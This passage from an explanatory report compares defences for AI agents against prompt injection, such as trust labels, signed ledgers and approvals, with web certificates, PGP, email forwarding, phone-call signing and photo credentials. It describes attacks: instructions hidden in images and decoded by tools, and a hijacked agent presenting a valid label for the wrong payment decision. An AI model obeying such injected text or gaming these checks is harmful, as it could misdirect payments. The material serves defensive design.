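The user's approval is one of the two ways to endorse a value, and TMA-NM accepts that approval even if the user gave it because of a false answer from the assistant. Showing the source next to the account number would help only if the user reads it and knows that an email isn't enough.

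PerMIT is stricter about what the agent may see. It treats all tool output as untrusted and keeps the text from the main model until somebody approves the exact words. The approval screen shows those words with their source and the user's original request. However, an approval covers that value with that tool indefinitely, whatever the task or amount, so a user who approves an account number for one invoice has also approved it for later ones. Louck's single-use approvals are safer for payments, although they interrupt the user more often.

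### Labelling hidden text when a tool decodes it

An attacker can hide an instruction in content that isn't readable text, such as an image. A text filter finds nothing, and the words appear only when a tool extracts them, so the agent receives them as the output of one of its own tools. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) propose attaching the trust label when the text is extracted. They treat any text a decoding tool produces as untrusted and prevent it from driving sensitive actions, rather than trying to detect suspicious images.

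The software that runs the tools keeps a list of the tools that decode content. When a listed tool returns text, the software records the text, the tool, the inputs and an untrusted label, and signs the record with a secret key that no agent can read. It stores the record in a ledger outside the agents and gives the agent the record's identifier. It also marks the agent's whole session as containing untrusted text, and the mark spreads to any other agent that receives a message from this one through the monitored channel.

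Before a payment or other sensitive call, the software looks up the identifiers the agent presents and traces all the inputs behind them. It blocks the call if a signature is invalid, a record is missing or any input is untrusted. It also blocks the call if the session contains untrusted decoded text that nobody has cleared, even if the agent hasn't mentioned that text.

### A valid label on the wrong decision

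Suppose decoded text tells an agent to make a payment. The agent has also read an entry in the company's supplier register, and that entry has a signed label marking it as trusted. The agent, if hijacked, could present the entry's label with the payment request and leave out the decoded text. The signature would be valid, but the label would belong to information that played no part in the decision to pay.

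Yocam and colleagues tested this kind of substitution, along with an ordinary attack and a forged label sent to another organisation's system. They removed one part of the defence at a time:

| Part removed | Ordinary attack | Valid label on the wrong decision | Forged label sent to another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Marking decoded text as untrusted | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
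| Signature | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Independent record | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Check before sensitive calls | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A system that can't see the ledger needs the signature to tell whether somebody changed a label before it arrived. Only the ledger stops the substitution, because it shows what the agent had read as well as what it chose to present. A company that signs its labels but lets agents decide which ones to submit would still be open to this attack.

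Without a defence, all 24 attacks in the set succeeded. A keyword filter and a pattern filter each missed 15 of them, or 62.5%. The full defence stopped all 24, but so did tracking untrusted data without signatures. The signature therefore did not improve the main result within a single organisation's system.

The figures for legitimate work come from only three tasks. Without endorsement, the agent completed two of them (67%). The software blocked the third, an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image. When an authorised person or policy could endorse that one value, with the endorsement logged, the agent completed all three (100%) and the attack still failed. This reasonably demonstrates that endorsement can work, but gives little idea of how many endorsements a busy accounts department would need.

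The agents ran on a model with only half a billion parameters. Software applies the blocking rule, so a stronger model wouldn't change it, but we can't tell from these tests how well the system would work on the longer, messier tasks that current agents do. The list of decoding tools also has to be complete. When the researchers left one off, the system treated its output as trusted and the attack succeeded.

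In the supplier example, the fraudster's notice is ordinary text that no tool needs to decode. Under the published rule, it would count as trusted unless the company also put its mail reader on the list. The method can therefore supplement labels on incoming text but can't replace them.

If one agent restates a decoded instruction in its own words and posts it somewhere the software doesn't monitor, a second agent can still read the post in a session that isn't marked as untrusted. Yocam and colleagues suggest treating everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. That would cover the paraphrase if the label stayed with the post, but the agent's harmless messages would also become untrusted, and someone would have to endorse them before other agents could act on them.

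## What did web certificates get right, and where did they fail?

Browsers have needed a way to check who is sending them content since the 1990s. Without such a check, a reply that appears to come from a bank's website could come from an attacker on the network. The web addresses this with a public key infrastructure (PKI), the organisations, rules and software that issue, check and withdraw statements about which cryptographic key belongs to which name. Investigators have documented its failures in detail, which makes it a useful precedent for anyone designing a similar system for agents.

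### From a domain name to a key

A certificate authority is an organisation that signs statements, called certificates, that bind a name to a public key. A website gets and uses one as follows:

1. The site's operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and asks an authority for a certificate for the site's domain name.
2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain, usually by asking for a random value to appear at a certain address on the site or in the domain's public records.
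3. The authority signs a small file containing the domain name, the public key, and a start and end date.
4. When a browser connects, the site sends this certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. A fraudster who had merely copied the certificate couldn't do this.
5. The browser checks that the name matches the address and that the certificate is in date. It then checks that the signatures lead back to an authority in its root store, a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or operating system.

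There is usually more than one signature to check, because authorities keep their main "root" keys offline. They use a root key to sign certificates for intermediate keys, and use the intermediate keys to sign websites' certificates.

An attacker who can redirect internet traffic might be able to answer the challenge in step 2 for somebody else's domain. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, sends its challenge from several places because an attacker who diverts traffic in one region often can't divert it everywhere. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) describes a plan to increase the number of places from five to seven in November 2026, with one request from the main data centre and six from elsewhere. The main request and enough of the others must succeed.

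### How encryption became normal

Before 2015, getting a certificate was mostly a complex manual process and often expensive, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). Only 39% of page loads used HTTPS, the version of the web's protocol that encrypts traffic and checks certificates. Let's Encrypt, run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, issued its first certificate in September 2015. Its certificates were free, and a program on the site's server could automatically request a certificate, answer the challenge and renew the certificate before it expired.

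Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate in 2020. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reported that Let's Encrypt served more than 700 million websites and issued ten million certificates on some days. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found its certificates on 60.7% of all websites in January.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Much of the remainder goes to private addresses such as home routers, which can't easily get certificates. For public sites alone, the 2025 figures were about 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates* quotes a global figure from Aas of around 80%, which is probably lower because it covers different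 browsers and users.

Aas doesn't claim all the credit, and browser makers clearly deserve some. Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure" for years, and since October 2026 it has asked users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users could overlook the label, and that it appeared only after the connection had exposed their data.

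Agent designers could copy both the automation and the warning. If developers have to record the origin of every tool result by hand, most probably won't, so the software that connects tools should do it by default. Warnings are more useful before an action than after it, provided they are rare. In Thompson and colleagues' trial, the median Chrome user saw fewer than one warning a week. Users of coding agents see permission requests far more often and approve nearly all of them.

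### Any authority could vouch for any name

Browsers originally trusted every authority in the root store to issue certificates for any domain. They would accept a certificate for Google from a small Dutch company as readily as one from the authority Google had chosen, so an attacker who broke into any one authority could impersonate any site.

The small Dutch company was DigiNotar. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, describes the attack. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all eight certificate servers. The investigators found 531 false certificates and warned that there could be more. An interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists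 the names on them, including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and several rival certificate authorities.

DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, withdrew the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month thought it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains. From 4 August, somebody used it to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, and could probably read their email. The attack became public in late August, when an Iranian user posted on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because Google had built in a rule that only certain authorities could vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't one of them.

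The investigators couldn't establish everything the intruder had done, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled. The intruder had tampered with the logs, so a clean log didn't prove that nothing had happened. DigiNotar kept its private keys in separate hardware that needed a smartcard to activate. But some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which indicated that DigiNotar had left keys active.

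A company that labels all its internal tools "trusted" repeats the web's original mistake, because a hijacked calendar tool could then supply a bank account number. The company would be safer if it specified which source may vouch for which kind of fact, as Google did for its own sites. Only the supplier register could vouch for account numbers, for example. This should be easier for agents than it was for the web, since a company has perhaps a few dozen tools and the web has hundreds of millions of sites. Domain owners can now publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for them, but the authorities check the list themselves, so an intruder who controls one could skip the check. The assistant's company should therefore put its rule in the payment software, where a hijacked tool can't change it.

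The altered logs are another reason to use a ledger outside the agents to record what they have read, as Yocam and colleagues propose.

### Partners who did the checking

Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, let four partner companies check applicants and issue certificates under its name, without marking which partner had issued each one. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, published evidence that one partner, CrossCert in South Korea, had issued certificates improperly. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the browser maker's official list of Symantec's failures, puts the confirmed total at 127. Some were for domains that neither company controlled, and others had typing errors in the domain name or "test" where the organisation's details should have been.

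CrossCert's staff had sometimes overridden compliance warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. Symantec replied that it had relied on independent audits and that the auditor had failed it. Mozilla found this unconvincing because the audits had obvious gaps. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, so the audit didn't cover every Symantec root under which CrossCert could issue certificates. Another partner, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor, and a later audit found that inadequately trained staff were issuing certificates there.

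Symantec closed the programme and promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert. It also promised to recheck any of the 20,000 or more certificates from its other partners that it found had been poorly checked. But it relied on the partners' own logs to find them, and Mozilla pointed out that these might be unreliable too.

Symantec had the right to delegate checks to CrossCert, and the signatures were valid, but browsers treated CrossCert's careless checks as Symantec's own. Something similar happens when a mail agent repeats a stranger's claim. An agent's records should therefore name whoever checked a claim, and a company shouldn't rely on that party's own account of how well it checked.

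Mozilla also bases its policy on what an authority can do rather than what it intends. If an intermediate key can sign website certificates, Mozilla requires an audit or technical limits, even if the key's holder plans to use it only for internal devices. The same rule would suit a mail agent that can send files, even if the company uses it only for summaries.

### Withdrawing a bad certificate

When an authority learns that a certificate is false or that somebody has stolen the key, it can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers have traditionally checked for revocation by downloading a list of revoked certificates from the authority or by asking the authority's server about a specific certificate.

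If the server didn't reply, most browsers connected anyway, since refusing would have made websites unreachable whenever an authority had technical trouble. But an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can usually also block the query. In 2012, Google engineer Adam Langley compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

Even when a browser received a reply about a certificate's status, the reply could be misleading. DigiNotar's server initially returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of, which was normal under the standard at the time. The false Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records, so browsers that checked it would have received "good". DigiNotar changed the default to "revoked" on 1 September, after the attack. Some older browsers, including Internet Explorer 6, never checked with the server.

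Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates in the CA/Browser Forum. In *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), its members accepted that revocation services don't adequately protect users at the internet's current size. A single page can load content from dozens of domains, each of which may require a separate query, and the queries also raise privacy concerns. Authorities often revoke certificates late, even when the rules set a deadline.

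Browser makers have partly worked around this by collecting revocations and sending them to browsers as updates, so the browser doesn't have to check with another server when it connects to a site. This is quicker for serious cases, but the browser maker has to learn about the bad certificate first.

A browser makes too many connections to stop whenever a check fails, but an AI assistant that pays a few invoices a day can refuse to pay until it gets an answer. DigiNotar reported unknown certificates as "good", which shows the danger of trusting unlabelled tool results by default, as Microsoft's release of FIDES does.

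Withdrawing a false claim is harder than withdrawing a certificate. A certificate has a serial number, so anyone with a copy can check whether it has been withdrawn. Once agents have copied a false account number into summaries and memory notes, nobody can withdraw it everywhere unless each of those texts still links to the email the number came from.

### The padlock

For more than two decades, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a site with a valid certificate. Many people took it to mean the site was honest. In 2023 Google said that only 11% of participants in its study understood precisely what the icon meant, and that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral symbol that year.

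A phishing site's certificate is usually correct. The fraudster does control the lookalike domain, so an authority that issues the certificate has followed the rules. Criminals can use the same free, automated service that encrypted most of the web, and an authority that tried to judge honesty would have to do so for hundreds of millions of sites.

Authorities did sell a more expensive certificate, for which they also checked the applicant's legal identity. Browsers displayed the company's name next to the padlock on sites with these certificates. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate. Browsers then showed his site under the name of the well-known payments company. He had a legal right to the name in Kentucky, so the authority made no mistake. Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying company names in the address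 bar in 2019.

A certificate binds a name to a key. It does not show whether the holder is honest, whether what the holder sends is true or safe, or who wrote the text the holder passes on. When the coding agent in the Invariant Labs demonstration read a stranger's instructions on GitHub, GitHub's certificate was valid, so checking it would have revealed nothing wrong.

A mark such as "verified" in an agent's input could cause the same misunderstanding, both in the model and in the person who approves the payment. A label that states exactly what somebody checked, such as "sender's domain confirmed, account number not checked", would be less misleading. But users ignored or misread the padlock for years, so better wording probably won't be enough without a rule in the payment software.

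### Public logs and the people who read them

The attack on DigiNotar led engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, a set of logs that anybody can search. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log to publishing the certificate. Chrome and many other browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.

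The log operator's software computes a fingerprint of every entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Anyone who saved an earlier version of that final fingerprint can check that the current log still contains all the older entries, so the operator can't secretly delete a certificate.

Public logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let the owner of the name find out. They worked well against Symantec, where an outsider could uncover problems that years of audits had missed. Ayer found CrossCert's certificates by searching the logs, and an earlier set of unauthorised Symantec test certificates, including one for Google's main site, had also appeared in them.

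The logs were less effective in the case of Fina, a Croatian certificate authority. Cloudflare runs a free public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Anyone able to impersonate it could send users to the wrong sites. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address.

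All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first. A post on the site Hacker News drew attention to them on 1 September. Two days later, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message to a public Mozilla mailing list, pointed out that three were still valid. By then, Cloudflare's staff had received two private reports and misjudged both. Fina had revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issuing them, but the other seven stayed valid for anywhere from nine days to more than three months.

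Cloudflare is an unusually well-equipped reader. It operates logs of its own and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these:

- Its alert system didn't handle certificates for numerical addresses.
- Its staff received too many notices about legitimate certificates to review them by hand and hadn't built good enough filters.
- Because of all those notices, it had left alerts off for some of its own domains.

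Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse them, an attacker would have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Apple, Chrome, Android and Mozilla did not. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it. Cloudflare still called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have issued these without logging them.

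Similarly, a log of everything an agent reads will help only if somebody has the time and knowledge to spot what is wrong. Domain owners can spot false certificates because they know which ones they ordered. In the supplier example, the supplier is best placed to recognise a false change of bank but can't see the company's logs. The company could notify the supplier of every change of bank, using the contact details it already had on file.

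### Removing an authority from the list

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority by dropping it from their root stores, so its certificates stop working for most users. They dropped DigiNotar within days of the news, and a court declared it bankrupt in September 2011.

Removing Symantec took much longer because so many sites depended on it. In *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the Chrome team said that a continuing pattern of problems had made it lose confidence in Symantec's infrastructure. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016. That October, 21 months after Ayer's findings, it stopped accepting the rest of those from the old system. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert. Chrome and Mozilla took a similar approach when they decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust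 after November 2024.

The threat of removal gives authorities a strong reason to follow the rules, and it works because a handful of browser makers control access to nearly all users. Agents have no equivalent. A company can disconnect a tool that repeatedly passes on false information, but the tool's owner will hardly notice losing one customer. Symantec's size protected it for a while, and a company that runs all its payments through one agent may find that agent just as hard to switch off. Such a company would be wise to have a replacement ready.

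### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate that expires soon does limited damage if it is wrong, even if no one revokes it. Browsers already enforce expiry dates reliably, without contacting anyone. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. All four browser makers and 25 certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against, and five authorities abstained.

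| From | Maximum lifetime of a certificate |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By 2029, certificate authorities will also have to recheck control of a domain before issuing a certificate if the last check is more than 10 days old. The limit before the change was 398 days. Let's Encrypt is moving faster. Its default certificate lifetime falls from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and, according to *Let's Encrypt Cuts Default Certificate Validity to 64 Days* (Arghire, 2026), to 45 in 2028. Site owners can also choose certificates that last only six days.

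The DigiNotar attack suggests how much shorter certificate lifetimes would help. The false Google certificate dated from 10 July 2011, and the attack ran from 4 to 29 August. A 47-day lifetime would have ended on 26 August, shortening the attack by only three days. With a six-day lifetime, even a certificate issued on 24 July, the date of the last traces of the intruder that investigators found, would have expired before the attack began, unless the intruder had given it a later start date. The 47-day limit is therefore more useful against stale certificates, such as those left over after a domain changes hands, than against an attacker who acts quickly.

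TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained from the vote, argued that 47 days was too drastic. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* quotes its concern that sites unable to automate renewal might go back to unencrypted HTTP, because browsers showed only a small warning for it. That concern was reasonable in 2025, but Chrome's new permission request has since made unencrypted sites much less attractive to run.

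The Forum's main argument is that a certificate records what was true when the authority issued it, and the older it is, the more likely it is that something has changed. This applies almost unchanged to agents, because a supplier's account number, a user's approval and a trust label that somebody raised after a check can also become outdated. Approvals and raised labels should therefore expire too, but PerMIT's do not.

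Short certificate lifetimes are practical on the web only because software renews the certificates. Software can also reread a register every day, but nobody will phone every supplier every 47 days. For facts that only a person can check, a company would do better to require a new check before an unusually large payment or when someone asks for a change.

### PGP's web of trust

Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting and signing email, in 1991. Instead of relying on central authorities, PGP users vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. The resulting network of signatures is called the web of trust.

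PGP separates the question of whether a key belongs to someone from the question of how far to rely on that person when they vouch for other people's keys. Suppose Ana meets Ben, compares his key's fingerprint with the one on her computer and signs the key. She is now confident that the key is Ben's, but she may well think that he signs anything his friends send him. Her software privately stores how far she relies on his vouching as no trust, marginal trust or full trust.

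GnuPG, a free program that works with the same kind of keys, combines the answers by accepting a stranger's key as genuine, by default, if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it. The signers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain back to Ana can't have more than five steps. Even after GnuPG accepts a key, Ana has to decide for herself whether to trust its owner as an introducer.

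The web's PKI combines the two questions. Every authority in the root store is in effect a fully trusted introducer, and the browser maker decides which authorities to trust for all its users. This is cruder, but users don't have to make any decisions themselves.

PGP took a lot of work to use, which is probably the main reason few people adopted it. Users had to meet or find another safe way to compare fingerprints, then judge how carefully their acquaintances checked other people's keys. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only a third succeeded. PGP was also of little use until the people a user wrote to had set it up too. A site with a certificate, by contrast, works immediately for everybody with a browser.

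The network was also easy to abuse, because anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key on the public servers that distributed keys. In 2019, attackers added tens of thousands of signatures to the keys of two prominent PGP developers, and some users' software became unusable when it downloaded those keys. GnuPG's developers then made the program by default ignore signatures from those servers that weren't made by the key's owner, which removed much of the web of trust's practical value.

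PGP's separate questions of who holds a key and whether to trust them to vouch for others suit agents better than they suited people. The assistant can be certain that a summary came from the mail agent without trusting that agent to vouch for a bank account. Making these trust decisions put users off PGP, but it is more manageable with agents because a company can make the decisions once and apply them to all its agents.

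The rule about three marginal introducers is riskier to copy because GnuPG counts the signatures without checking whether the signers are independent. Louck found the same weakness in monitors that only count sources.

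## Can signatures help agents trust content from other organisations?

A web certificate identifies the site at the other end of a connection, which is enough if the site wrote what it sends. Email, phone calls and photographs often pass through several intermediaries, and engineers have spent years trying to sign them so that the final recipient can still check their origin. An assistant has much the same problem when it receives a supplier's notice through another company's agent.

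### Forwarded email

A receiving mail server can check a sender in two main ways. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the message in the domain's name. A third standard, DMARC, requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

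Forwarding can break both checks. If a supplier emails a mailing list, the mailing list's server sends out the copies, and that server isn't on the supplier's SPF list. If the mailing list adds a footer, the text no longer matches the supplier's DKIM signature, so a genuine email looks like a forgery. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) points out that senders can't realistically list every system that might forward their mail.

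Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental standard from 2019, let each forwarder check an incoming message, record the results, and sign the record along with the message it sent on. The final server could then read in the mailing list's record that the supplier's signature had been valid when the message reached the list. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, this gives the server "the list says (the supplier says r)", and the server still needs a reason to trust the list. A fraudster can also run a forwarder and sign a false record stating that a forged message passed every check.

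ARC's designers left receivers to decide which forwarders to trust. To decide well, a receiver needed a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, and Adams and Levine report that nobody managed to build one for the whole internet in ten years. Receivers instead kept short lists of forwarders they accepted, which gave attackers a reason to break into those forwarders or imitate them. ARC also recorded that a forwarder had changed a message, but not what it had changed. It worked best inside single organisations, where the operator already trusted all the servers.

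In April 2026, Adams and Levine proposed that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, reclassify ARC as "historic". The change would discourage new use without forcing existing users to stop. CaptainDNS's *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026) noted in June that Gmail and Apple's iCloud still required ARC in some cases.

The proposed successor to DKIM borrows some of ARC's ideas. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, describe a chain in which every system that forwards a message adds a signature. Each signature covers the addresses the message is travelling between, so a receiver can detect a spammer who resends one validly signed message to a million other people. A forwarder that changes the message must also include a "recipe" for reversing the change, so the receiver can remove the mailing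 list's footer and check the supplier's original signature.

DKIM2 was still a draft on 1 November 2026. CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* (2025, updated July 2026) reports that three separate implementations had worked together that month.

Recipes suit small edits such as adding a footer. If a mail agent replaces an email with a two-line summary, the recipe for restoring the original has to contain nearly the whole email. An agent that summarises signed mail should therefore pass on the original too, so that other software can check it.

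### Phone calls

STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for signing phone calls, was meant to stop callers from displaying numbers they have no right to use. The phone company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number together with one of three attestation levels. A proposal from the US telecoms regulator, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), defines them as follows:

| Level | What the phone company claims |
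|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B |

A company that passes calls from abroad into the American network signs them at level C. That signature shows little more than where the call entered the network, but that can still help investigators trace it.

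Large American phone companies had to start signing calls in mid-2021. According to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), robocalls then rose to a record 5.5 billion in October 2022, and robocallers had many of their calls signed to look more legitimate. About a quarter of calls signed at level B and a third of those signed at level C were robocalls.

The shares are now much lower. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use the vendor's software, classed 3.2% of calls as robocalls. The share was 1.6% for calls with an A, 3.8% for those with a B and 7.8% for those with a C. The drop doesn't measure the effect of signing, because the earlier figures may come from a different sample, and regulators and call-blocking companies were also acting against robocalls in those years.

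If the August figures are right, an A roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, and a C multiplies them by about two and a half. That is useful to a spam filter that weighs many signals, but an A on its own would be a very weak reason to send anyone money.

The averages also don't show how the worst phone companies sign calls. TransNexus looked at the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic and found that 71% of their signed calls had an A. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association study of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

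Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls that displayed false numbers and played an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had accepted, without checking, its customer's claim to be entitled to use the numbers. The signatures were cryptographically valid, so a phone company checking them would have found nothing wrong.

The FCC thinks the main cause of wrong attestations is that the rules don't specify how a phone company must verify a customer's link to a number. The technical standard leaves this to each company's own policy. A company may also sell service through several layers of resellers and never learn who is calling. The FCC has proposed accepting the link only if the company that signs the call assigned the number itself, or the caller's provider presents a certificate from the company that did. The decision would then rest with a company that knows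 who was given the number. A rule that only the supplier register may vouch for account numbers would do the same for payments.

Many calls also lose their signatures on the way. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based links and that many calls still cross older ones, which drop the attestation. Nassar (2026), in *Robocalls*, cites research attributing the failure of signing to reduce robocalls to these older links and to foreign calls, and says robocallers have adapted to both gaps. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected some companies of deliberately using old links to "launder their identity from the calls they authenticated".

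In August 2026, 54.8% of calls in TransNexus's data still had a signature when they arrived. TNS, which sells call-screening services, found that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed and verified in 2025.

A phone company that abuses its signatures can lose the right to make them. The *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) from STI-GA, the industry body that sets the rules, describes many removals and additions in 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders. That suggests the threat of removal depends heavily on a regulator with legal powers, which a network of AI agents run by companies in many countries would not have.

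### Photographs

Content Credentials attach a signed history to an image, video, recording or document. The industry coalition behind them is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a camera takes a picture, it writes statements about the file, such as when and how it was made, adds a fingerprint of the contents and signs the result. An editing program can add its own signed statement about what it changed.

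A valid C2PA credential shows that nobody has altered the file or its history since the signing, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA says that a credential doesn't show that the content is true. Anyone can remove the credential from a file, although an invisible watermark may let a program find a stored copy of the credential.

The history gets weaker when somebody combines several files. A collage normally doesn't contain the full original photographs, so a reader can't check their fingerprints. Later readers rely instead on the editing program's record of checking each photograph when the user added it. ARC's forwarders likewise recorded the result of checking a signature that nobody else could check any more. If somebody crops an image with a program that doesn't support credentials, the next program to sign the image also implicitly vouches for the crop.

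A 2025 fault in a Nikon camera showed how a credential can go wrong at the start. On 27 August, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Nikon said that this would enable users to prove that a photo was taken with one of its cameras. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack had found a way around it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane:

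1. Horshack converted the picture into Nikon's own raw file format.
2. He inserted the data into a file from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate.
3. He used the first camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines shots into one image. The camera accepted the prepared file as one of the shots and signed the result.

The signed image was an exact digital copy of the fake, not a photo of a screen. The camera signed whatever came out of its image processing without checking that its sensor had captured it, so Horshack got the signature without stealing Nikon's key or breaking the cryptography. A document search tool that signed all its results would have the same flaw if a fraudster could upload an invoice for it to find.

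Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, but a camera that stayed offline could continue signing. The available checking programs still accepted the pug image because they didn't look for revoked certificates by default. They rejected it when that check was switched on. Horshack asked the developers of one program to change the default. Browsers had a similar problem with revoked web certificates more than a decade earlier.

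### What agents can sign

Companies whose agents deal with outsiders face all of these problems together. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that agents from different organisations may share no identity provider, permission system or audit log, and may be unable to check one another's claimed identity or abilities. They propose shared ledgers as part of the solution, but accept that a ledger can't determine whether retrieved information is true or a tool call is safe.

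*Agent Cards.* Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets agents built by different companies exchange tasks and messages. An agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file listing the agent's skills, web addresses and login methods. AG2's *Card Signing*, from the makers of a toolkit for building agents, explains that another agent reads the card before it has any reason to trust it. Someone who can alter the card can redirect messages to another computer, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have.

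The operator can sign the card so that any changes can be detected. The software first puts the text into a standard form, so differences in spacing or order don't matter. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, the signature comes with a key's name and the web address of the key set that contains it. If a program accepted any address, an attacker could fool it by writing a false card, signing it with a new key and giving that key's address. The program therefore needs its own list of acceptable signers. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says it also needs a policy for revoked keys and cards.

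Operators don't have to sign their cards, and AG2 doesn't check signatures unless a developer turns checking on. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and specification.website describes adoption as early. Even a verified signature covers only the operator's description of the agent. It doesn't cover the agent's later messages or show that the agent can do what the card says.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an official registry, a public directory of MCP servers that opened in preview in September 2025. To publish under a name, a developer has to prove control of the matching GitHub account or web domain, so the registry verifies the link between a name and a publisher. It stores a description of each server and a pointer to its code, but not the code itself, and it leaves security checks on the code to others.

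MCP's specification adds that agent software should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sensible, since an attacker who writes a harmful tool can also describe it as harmless. But each company must still decide which servers to trust, as with forwarders under ARC.

*Name services.* Security researchers proposed the Agent Name Service in 2025, and OWASP has published a version. The service works like the directory behind web addresses. An agent's operator registers a name, a certificate authority signs a certificate for it, and the service answers queries with a signed record of where the agent is and what it offers. The domain seller GoDaddy runs a service on this model that ties agents' names to web domains. The certificate links an agent's name to a key but does not cover the agent's answers. The system also inherits the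 weaknesses of the web's certificate authorities.

*Signed web requests.* Website owners want to know which company's agent is visiting, partly because scrapers pretend to be well-known agents. An IETF group is developing a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent's operator signs a few details of each request, usually the site's name, a time limit and the location of the operator's public keys. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The scheme helps a site recognise an agent, but it doesn't help the agent judge the site, because the page the site returns carries no such signature.

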